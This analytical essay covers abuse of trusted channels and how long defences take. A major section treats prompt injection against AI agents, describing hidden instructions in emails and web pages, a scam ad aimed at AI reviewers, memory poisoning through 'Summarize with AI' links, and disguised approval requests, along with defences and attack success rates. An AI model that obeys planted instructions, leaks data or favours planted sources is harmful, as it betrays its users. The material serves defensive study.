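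The disputed dates affect the median more than removing any single episode does. The median lag is 15 years using the shortest lag in every range, and 28 years using the longest and treating caller ID as still open. Most of that difference comes from how one defines when a defence starts to count, which better records would not settle.

There is also the uncertainty of a small sample. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, give the usual formula for it, named after Greenwood:

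$$\operatorname{Var}[S(t)] = S(t)^2 \sum_{t_i \le t} \frac{d_i}{n_i(n_i - d_i)}$$

At 17 years, with caller ID closed, the sum is 0.136. The standard error is 0.45 × √0.136, or about 0.17, so the 95 per cent interval for the share still open runs from 12 to 78 per cent. Repeating this for every row shows that a share of one half is compatible with lags of 12 to 27 years with caller ID closed and 12 to 29 years with it open. These intervals are probably too narrow, since Greenwood's formula understates the variance in small samples, as *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* points out.

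Medical statisticians would trust little of this curve. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* cites advice to stop estimating in a small study once fewer than ten patients remain, which would end this curve after Zoom. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* gives a more lenient rule, cutting the curve off when fewer than five remain. If caller ID is counted as closed, that happens at 17 years, which is also the median.

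Seven of the eight closed cases took about ten years or more, so long lags are common among well-known episodes. The Zoom case shows that a much faster response is possible. The ten cases are not enough to determine whether the typical lag is nearer 12 years or 27. They also don't provide a reliable probability that a new case will close within, say, three years, because only one closed that early.

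### Forgotten repairs and shared causes

These intervals assume that the ten cases are a fair sample of all such episodes, which they almost certainly are not. Historians and journalists write about weaknesses that caused trouble for decades, while a problem that a company fixes in a month may leave only a line in its release notes. Microsoft fixed OneNote quickly, for example, and few people would list that episode among important security failures.

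Adding five forgotten cases that were fixed within a year would lower the median from 17 years to 12, and adding eight would lower it to under a year. Nobody has counted such cases, but eight does not seem like many across the history of the telephone, email, the web and electronic payments. The estimate is therefore better suited to abuses that have already lasted a few years than to all newly discovered weaknesses.

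Leaving out unfinished cases has the opposite effect, making the lag look shorter. If caller ID is still open and an analyst keeps only episodes with a known end date, the seven remaining cases have a median of 15 years, compared with 20 when open cases are included. Some abuses have also gone on for years without anyone naming or recording them, so they are missing even from lists meant to include open cases.

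This also makes it hard to tell whether defences are getting faster. The two closed episodes that began in 1995 took 27 and 29 years, the one that began in 2012 took 12, and the one that began in 2020 took a few weeks. The later lags may look shorter because any slow cases from recent years must still be open. An abuse that began in 2012, for example, cannot have a lag of 27 years until 2039. The Kaplan–Meier method allows for open cases that are on the list, but it assumes that early and late cases have the same chance of closing after a given time. That assumption is doubtful here because software companies can now update products over the internet, which AT&T could not do with its switches in 1961.

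D'Arrigo and colleagues also list the assumption that unfinished cases would have the same chance of closing later as those still under observation. This is reasonable for a patient who moves to another city, but less so for cloned voices, where the defence depends on millions of families agreeing on a code word and remembering to use it. If such cases are harder to close than the others, the estimated median is too low.

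Four of the ten cases also form two related pairs. Email and phishing habits both start with the AOL attacks of 1995. Microsoft made the decisions about both AutoRun and Office macros, and each time it weighed customers' complaints against security. If we count each pair as one case, the median of the remaining eight is 15 or 17 years, depending on which Microsoft case we keep. The median hardly changes, but having fewer cases makes the evidence for it weaker.

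Finally, abuse may fall after a defence is introduced for reasons that have little to do with it. For example, the *DNC Data Book 2025* from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reports that complaints to the Do Not Call Registry about unwanted calls fell from about 5.0 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 2.1 million in 2024. Large phone companies had to start signing calls in June 2021, but that may not explain the whole fall.

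But robocall complaints had peaked in the 2017 fiscal year, four years before the signing deadline, according to The Independent. When the FTC announced the 2024 figures, it pointed to its own work, including a large crackdown on illegal telemarketing in 2023 and a new rule against impersonating businesses and government. The fall in complaints therefore has at least three possible explanations. It has also partly reversed, since complaints rose by about a quarter in 2025, to 2.6 million, though the FTC notes that this was still 48 per cent below 2021.

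These problems mostly affect the last column of the first table. Microsoft's AutoRun change, for example, can be dated whether or not it caused the later fall in infections. But the problems also affect how to interpret the first lag, because making a defence compulsory does not by itself show that people have become much safer.

### Who has to act

A defence might arrive sooner when a single company can introduce it. The table groups the ten cases by who had to act, with AT&T counted as a single company because it ran most of the long-distance network.

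| Who had to act | Cases | Lags in years |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Zoom, AutoRun, telephone tones, Office macros | 0.1, 10, 20, 27 |
| Many operators | SQL injection, email | 15, 29 |
| A legislature or regulator | Bank transfers, caller ID | 12, 17 (or open after 22) |
| Every user | Cloned voices, phishing habits | Open after 7, open after 31 |

The expected advantage of having one company control the product barely appears. The four one-company cases have a median lag of 15 years, compared with 16 for the other four closed cases if caller ID closed in 2021. One company was responsible for both the shortest lag and one of the longest. Control over a product lets a company act quickly, but Microsoft and AT&T had reasons to wait, and nobody could overrule them.

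The grouping is also partly a matter of judgement. Email is in the second group because thousands of senders had to adopt authentication, but Gmail and Yahoo finally made it compulsory for bulk senders. Moving email to the first group would raise that group's median to 20 years. With only two to four cases in each group, we can't reliably rank the groups when moving one case changes the result this much.

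Comparing kinds of law is a little more informative. Legislatures and regulators acted fairly quickly when they only had to punish or prohibit the abuse. The French telegraph law came about 3 years after the first bribes, and the FCC's ruling on AI voices came 5 years after the first reported fraud. The American federal laws on false caller ID and forged email took 6 and 8 years. Rules that made banks or phone companies protect their customers took 12 and 17 years. Caller ID is the best evidence, because Congress responded to the same abuse in both ways, and the duty to sign calls came 11 years after the ban on deceptive numbers. A ban costs honest companies little, whereas a duty to protect customers gives them a reason to ask for exemptions and more time. However, the faster laws did less, because many of the callers they applied to were abroad.

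Neither case that depends on every user has closed, so that group has no median lag. D'Arrigo and colleagues describe the same situation in a study of glaucoma patients, where more than half of one group had not got worse by the end. Comparing the user-dependent cases with the others is partly circular, because a case counts as closed only when a defence becomes the default or compulsory. Cases that depend on a habit could hardly have closed under that definition, since nobody can switch on a habit for everyone on a particular day. An employer can make ringing back compulsory from a set day, but only for its own staff.

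## Prompt injection against AI agents, 2022 to 2026

Prompt injection is another unsolved problem. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022, and four years later no developer can promise that an AI agent will ignore every instruction an attacker plants in what it reads. But defences have improved quickly. The best models now resist most of the attacks in published tests, and some designs make certain attacks impossible by limiting what the agent can do. The attacks that researchers had found in live use by early 2026 were mostly crude.

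### How an email becomes an instruction

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox. The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs it, and the two take turns:

1. The program gives the model one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, such as reading and sending email.
2. The model writes a request to read the inbox, and the program fetches the messages.
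3. The program adds the messages to the text and passes all of it back to the model.
4. The model writes either a summary or another tool request, which the program carries out.

Anyone who emails the user can put words into the text at step 3. If the email contains an instruction to forward last month's messages to the sender's address, the model may write that request at step 4, and the program can't determine whose words led to it. The sender can hide the instruction from the user by making it white on a white background, and the model can often still read it because it receives the text without its colours. Planting an instruction in an email this way is an indirect attack. In a direct attack, the person typing to the model supplies the instruction.

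The harm depends on what the agent can read and do. An agent that only summarises public web pages may produce a misleading summary. If it can also read private email, it has access to data an attacker could steal, and the ability to send messages or make payments gives the attacker a way to steal it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model called Claude Fable 5.1, describes any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

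Agents that use a web browser are especially exposed to prompt injection. Any page, advertisement or embedded document could contain malicious instructions, as Anthropic explains in an article about its browser agent, and the agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

### From pranks to a scam advertisement

The first attacks were direct. Within days of Willison's post, Twitter users were putting new instructions in their replies to a bot that promoted remote work, which made it post nonsense. The security company Preamble says it had reported the flaw to OpenAI that May, calling it "command injection".

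Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect attack in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that text hidden in a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot while a user was talking to it.

By 2025 researchers were attacking products that had access to private data. In June, Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak company information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. In August the browser company Brave showed that a Reddit comment could make Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity, leak a user's email address and a login code.

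In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported an attack by a real scammer, who was selling "military glasses" on a page with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden instructions telling any AI system that reviewed advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page. The scammer had shrunk some of the text to zero size, placed some off the screen, encoded some and translated some into other languages, so that a filter would have to catch every version.

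Unit 42 calls this the first reported attempt to get a scam past an AI advertisement reviewer. Other indirect attacks were already in live use. Job applicants had hidden requests to be hired in their CVs, and academics had hidden requests for good reviews in their papers. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which the trick worked on an advertisement checker in use, so the scammer's page may have fooled nobody, unlike Ralph Barclay's blue box, which did make free calls.

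Unit 42's longer report, in March 2026, describes twelve live cases. Some pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, buy running shoes or delete a database. The most common aim, at 28.6 per cent, was to make the agent produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe. Attempts to destroy data accounted for 14.2 per cent. Unit 42 grades the severity of each case by what the attacker wanted, because it can rarely see whether an attack worked. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if it had no chance of success. Most attackers did not try very hard to hide their instructions, and the most common method, at 37.8 per cent, was plain visible text.

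### Google's search of the web

Google looked for such pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. It published the results in April 2026. The search had three stages:

1. A program picked out pages with phrases that are common in prompt injections.
2. Google's Gemini model judged what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
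3. People checked the results.

Most of the first matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it. A search for instructions to AI could easily pick up Unit 42's report, which opens with a request that AI agents not follow the commands it describes.

The remaining pages included pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests to recommend one business over its competitors, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away, one of which sent them to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and they were less sophisticated than the methods researchers had published in 2025. Some pages contained instructions to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought the simple example it examined was unlikely to work.

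Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure is weak evidence of growth. Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the rise could be from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 1,000 to 1,320, which could not. The monthly archives also vary in size by up to half, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

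The search also left out most social media and all private email. An attacker who wanted to rob a particular company through its email agent would have no reason to post instructions on a public page. Google's results show that the open web was not yet full of competent attacks, but not whether inboxes were.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint, in its own search, found the same wording on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor the other company that searched found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

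| Event | Date | Time since September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Willison names the attack, and pranksters hijack a live bot | September 2022 | – |
| Researchers describe the indirect attack | February 2023 | 5 months |
| Aim Security shows an attack on a product with private data | June 2025 | 2 years 9 months |
| Unit 42 reports the scam advertisement | December 2025 | 3 years 3 months |
| Google's count of malicious pages is up 32% in three months | February 2026 | 3 years 5 months |

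Defenders therefore had almost three years between the description of the indirect attack and the scam advertisement. They did not remove the flaw in that time, and there are good reasons to think they could not have.

### Why there may be no complete cure

In May 2024, Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* compared language models with the old telephone network, which carried commands and calls on the same channel until AT&T separated them. Schneier expected defences against prompt injection to be piecemeal, as AT&T's were before the separation. He thought the same fix would not work for language models, because their usefulness depends on what they read changing what they do. A user who asks an agent to book the hotel her sister recommends in an email wants the email to affect the booking.

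David C reaches a similar conclusion from the way the models work. Unlike a database, a language model has no separate place for instructions. It only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to the user's words, mark the text that came from outside, or add a detector. David C thinks these measures help, but they impose a distinction the model itself doesn't have. He has less hope for lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

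He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its powers for someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises programmers to limit the damage an attack can do and, where even a small remaining risk is unacceptable, to consider not using a language model.

OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, even though the company sells agents and so had a commercial reason to be more optimistic.

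These arguments are strong for current models but don't prove that no future model could separate instructions from data. Schneier wrote in 2024 that somebody would one day work out how to do this. By July 2026, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he was calling prevention "impossible in the general case", though he added that developers were getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader replied that the research he had linked to didn't prove this and that a different kind of model might avoid the problem. The reader seems right that the research isn't proof, but nobody has yet put such a model into general use.

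### Keeping the commands away from the email

A developer can also build the separation around the model, in the ordinary program that runs it. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user tells her agent to pay the builder's latest invoice:

1. One model sees only her request. It writes a short program that finds the builder's latest email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
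2. A second model reads the email and returns those two values. It has no tools, so it can't send or pay anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks a set of security rules before every action.

If an email contains an instruction to forward the user's messages, nothing happens, because the program CaMeL runs has no step for forwarding them. In this respect CaMeL works much like a parameterised query.

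But the attacker can still supply a false value. The couple who paid £25,000 to a fake builder would still have lost it if an agent had followed the correct steps with the fraudster's account number. The security rules have to deal with this, for example by requiring the user to approve any payment to an account number that came from an email. If users get too many of these requests, they may approve them without looking, as many people did with Office macros.

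Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks such as managing a calendar, making payments and booking travel. With its security guarantees in place, it completed 77 per cent of them, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84 per cent completed by an agent with no defence. The gap would be larger for a user who often says "do whatever my boss asks for in her email", because the first model can't plan the steps without reading the message.

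*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, June 2025) states the general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule. In one, a separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer. A company could use this design to screen CVs, with each model returning a score from 1 to 10. An applicant who hid instructions in his CV might still raise his own score, but he couldn't change anyone else's or make the system send an email. The paper works through examples but doesn't measure how much each design reduces an agent's usefulness.

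David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while an agent is handling text from someone, it should have no more powers than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This would stop the theft of the user's messages, but it would also stop the agent from paying a builder's invoice.

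### How often attacks succeed

Most agents on the market rely on the model and the filters around it to resist attacks, so their safety depends on how often an attack gets through. The security company Gray Swan runs a widely used test with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers. The test uses attacks from public competitions that work on many models. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 report has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, in which agents write code, use tools or control a computer screen. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking private data or making a payment.

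| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another company | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | – | – | 24–53% |

The Claude models ran without filters made specifically for prompt injection, while the other companies' models ran in their public versions, with whatever protection those include.

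Measured success rates for prompt injection depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Schneier's post of July 2026 quotes a rate of 2.0 per cent against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8 per cent, after the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic had changed how it ran the models.

Even the ranking of models can change. OpenAI tested three versions of GPT-5.6 with its own indirect attacks, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results. The figures for Gray Swan's test are the ones that Schneier quotes.

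| Version of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's test, average per attack | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna did best in OpenAI's test and worst in Gray Swan's, so a company that relied on only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong agent. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded only about 0.05 per cent of the time, which suggests that OpenAI has protected its models much better from their users than from the content they read.

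The rates above describe the products of summer 2026, and a few months can make a large difference. Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September, and in November *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's next release.

### When the attacker adapts

A fixed list of attacks is an easier test than an attacker who changes methods until one works, so Anthropic also used Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan that learns from its results. The table gives the rates for Fable 5.1. The browser test used attacks that people had developed against an older Claude model.

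| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Writing code | 200 | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a screen | 200 | Off | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Controlling a screen | 200 | On | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | Off | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Using a browser | 10 | On | 0% | 0 of 110 |

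The coding rows use the stronger of two versions of Shade. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it was then tested on, which Anthropic reasonably calls a very generous assumption. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target is set up, and might be noticed while making 200 attempts. Still, the safeguards cut the number of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but only two of the scenarios compromised without them withstood every attempt with them.

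No attacks succeeded in 110 browser scenarios. This is encouraging, but the test was easier because the attackers had not adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. The true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent for attacks of the same kind, and it is unknown for new ones.

Anthropic uses a filter to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking, and when the filter is triggered, an older model called Opus 4.8 answers instead. Every successful attack in the stronger coding test came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and followed none of the planted instructions. The filter had therefore made honest users easier to attack, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

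A more capable model isn't always safer either. In the same test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 90.93 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 19.47 per cent of the time against Sonnet 5, a less capable model.

### Why a low rate per attempt can mislead

As with the 20 employees and the phishing email, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, if each has probability $p$, is:

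$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the formula tends to overestimate attackers' success in real tests. The table compares its predictions with results for Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*), GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier's post), and Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a screen without safeguards (VentureBeat).

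| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is too high because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the browser test without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 26 of the 110 scenarios would have had at least one success. The successes were instead concentrated in 10 scenarios. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker much more in scenarios where the agent is already weak.

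If an attacker simply keeps trying, the actual risk usually lies between the single-attempt rate and the formula's figure. That range is still wide. For Opus 4.5, the risk after 100 attempts was 13 times the risk after one. If the attacker learns from each failure, the risk could exceed the formula's figure, since later attempts would be more likely to succeed than the first.

An attacker can also make one attempt on each of many people. If 0.1 per cent of agents obeyed his email, sending it to a million of them would hijack about 1,000. But many of those agents would be running the same model, so the email would tend to work on a great many of them or on hardly any. An average of 1,000 could therefore come from a large chance of no victims and a small chance of far more than 1,000.

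David C advises companies to log what their agents read and do, and to investigate failed tool requests, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, which gives defenders a chance to detect the attack.

### Training on old attacks, and new defaults

Developers can also collect successful attacks and retrain the model to resist them. Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily make the model more resistant. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They used two automatic attackers on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained a separate copy on each attacker's successes. They then tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks that the original model had failed.

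| Attacker | Successful attacks used for training | Tasks hijacked by the best new attack |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |

The model with more training examples was easier to hijack in three of the four versions of the experiment. The researchers think the larger training set contained thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. With only 40 tasks, a difference of eight could partly be luck, but their explanation fits David C's warning about endless rewording.

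The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new kinds of trick and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks (64.95 per cent) and the original completed 60 (61.86 per cent), so the protection didn't make it less useful. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still broke into up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak spots tested. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on the largest models.

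Some protection is already on by default. Anthropic says that its office agent, Claude Cowork, always checks incoming text for planted instructions, and that its programming agent, Claude Code, now starts in "auto mode", which also checks the agent's actions before they happen. An attack has to get past both checks. Anthropic had switched these on for everyone through its own products by September 2026, much as Zoom did with passwords. This was four years after Willison's post and nine months after Unit 42 reported the scam advertisement.

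These checks are not yet enough to close the case. They cover one company's products, and the incoming check, used alone, left 36 of 40 coding scenarios open to the strongest attacker. No public data series shows a fall in real attacks. The case has been open for a little over four years if counted from the first pranks in September 2022, or one year if counted from the scam advertisement.

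## Users' trust in what assistants say and do

An attacker can profit from an agent without hijacking it. If a business owner asks an assistant which accounting software to buy and acts on the answer, the attacker only has to change that answer. In this case, the assistant itself is the newly trusted channel.

People abuse users' trust in assistants in at least three ways. They publish content that leads assistants to recommend a product or repeat a falsehood, they get false entries into an assistant's stored memory, and they count on users to approve an agent's requests without reading them. Companies are already planting recommendations and memories to win customers. The evidence on careless approvals comes mostly from usage figures and demonstrations.

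### Planted recommendations and falsehoods

In March 2023 Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, added a line of white text to his web page asking Bing's chatbot to mention that he was a time travel expert, and it did. This harmless test is one of the earliest documented cases of someone planting text to change what an assistant tells other people.

Riedl's text was an instruction, so a good enough filter might have caught it. But a website can also state something false, which a filter for instructions wouldn't catch. The assistant can then avoid repeating the falsehood only if it has better sources or gives the site little weight.

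Estimates of how often chatbots repeat planted falsehoods differ widely. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the stories in about 33 per cent of answers. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found that 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites. NewsGuard worded some of its questions as if the false story were true, which probably raised its figure. The *Misinformation Review* study suggested that chatbots cite such sites mainly when few reliable ones cover the subject. If so, a false story about an obscure company would be easier to plant than one about a famous politician.

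### False entries in memory

Many assistants store facts about a user, such as her job or the style she prefers, and use them in later conversations. A false entry can affect answers long after she has closed the page it came from. In May 2024, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used outside content to make it store false facts, such as that the user was 102 years old. That September he planted an instruction that made ChatGPT keep sending him the user's conversations. OpenAI blocked the route the data took, but outside text could still create memories.

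Less than two years later, ordinary businesses were using the technique for marketing. Microsoft (2026) describes how it works:

1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog.
2. The button is a link to an assistant, and the web address contains a prompt the company has written.
3. When a reader clicks, the assistant opens with that prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
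4. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company when the reader later asks for advice.

Training a model to prioritize the user's words doesn't help much here, because the link puts the company's words into the user's message.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses, not criminal gangs, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the companies sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, one of which offers ready-made code for the buttons. The tools' makers promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory".

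These figures count attempts. They don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry or whether anyone bought anything as a result, so the harm could be anywhere from negligible to serious. Microsoft notes that success varied between assistants and over time. The count also comes from email traffic, so it would miss buttons that appeared only on websites. Thirty-one is therefore best read as a minimum for the number of companies trying this.

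An honest company's site can also give scammers a way to influence an assistant. Microsoft warns that if an assistant has stored a site as authoritative, it may give extra weight to everything on the site, including a scammer's comment under an article.

Microsoft says its assistant Copilot now filters known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content and lets users see and delete stored memories. In several cases, the company could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. This suggests progress, though Microsoft gives no success rate from before or after the changes.

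Users have less control over the memory of dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. A dot shares memories with ChatGPT, but users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories", according to OpenAI's help pages, as quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but doesn't delete what the dot already has. So a user who clicked one of these buttons last month can check Copilot's memories for the false entry, but not her dot's.

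### Approving without reading

Approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests because there are so many of them, is older than AI agents. In a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17 per cent of Android users paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. In September 2022, an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems kept trying to log in. Each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone, and the contractor eventually accepted one.

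In September 2025, the security company Checkmarx demonstrated an attack that exploits users' trust in an AI agent's approval requests. It planted text that made Anthropic's Claude Code show a long approval request with the dangerous part out of view. A user who glanced at the visible lines and approved would have run the attacker's command.

The best figures on the number of requests come from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In its default mode, Codex works freely inside a restricted area of the computer (a sandbox) and asks the user before doing anything outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a replacement in which a second AI agent reviews those requests. They illustrate it with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

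| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Rejected, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Rejected, after which Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under the old system, a person would have received all 720 requests from outside the sandbox. If the reviewer's decisions were right, someone who approved every request without looking would have been correct 99 per cent of the time but let through all seven bad actions. Such a user learns from experience not to check, like the bank customer who believes every caller.

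Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent requests also make people less safe by leading them to use Full Access mode, which removes the restrictions altogether. With automatic review, Codex stops to ask a human about 200 times less often. But users now have to trust the reviewer, which OpenAI says still catches "many", though not all, of the actions people would want stopped.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of its requests. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved about 99 per cent, so human users, if anything, refused more often. But the two products ask about different things, and a programmer may refuse a safe request because she wants the work done another way. A better test would mix a few harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many people refused the harmful ones.

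There are also signs of sensible caution. Anthropic's study of Claude Code in February 2026 found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. Most of these people are programmers who can recognise a bad command. Someone whose agent is comparing broadband prices may be much less able to tell when to step in.

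### Do people check the answers?

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested how an AI assistant's answers affect people's accuracy, using three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants solved short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and could consult an assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant answered correctly. In the first experiment, compared with people working alone, participants with access to the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect.

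On these figures, people would gain overall from an assistant that was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, since 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Relying on a good assistant is therefore reasonable on average. But an attacker can make the assistant wrong on one question of his choosing, and most users will have no particular reason to check that answer.

Behaviour outside the laboratory is consistent with this. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its results, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of these visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. Many of the searches were probably for trivial facts, so the 1 per cent figure understates how often people check things that matter to them.

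*GenAI Advertising* (Tang and colleagues, 2024) is the experiment closest to a planted recommendation. In it, 179 people used a chatbot whose answers contained no advertisements, labelled advertisements or unlabelled ones. Participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the advertisements, they called them manipulative and intrusive. A general warning to be careful probably wouldn't have helped them much, because they cared about the bias but had trouble seeing it.

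The information an assistant shows alongside its answer affects how much people rely on it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with an assistant's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the assistant's answers, both right and wrong. When the assistant also gave sources, participants relied less on the wrong answers.

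Users also have reason to check an assistant's work even when nobody is attacking them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the most advanced agents failed more than a third of the time on ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks built from more than 10 million real interactions.

### Muse, dots and the speed of adoption

Agents that act for ordinary consumers spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. The figure doesn't show how many of them used Muse regularly or had given it access to their email. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*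 that Muse is free where it is available and can watch eBay listings or flag emails the user may have missed.

OpenAI began more cautiously. When it launched dots on 29 September, personal accounts needed a Pro subscription, which costs at least $100 a month. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that the chief executive, Sam Altman, said dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. About nine weeks later, on 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots are on by default for its largest business customers, on the Enterprise plan.

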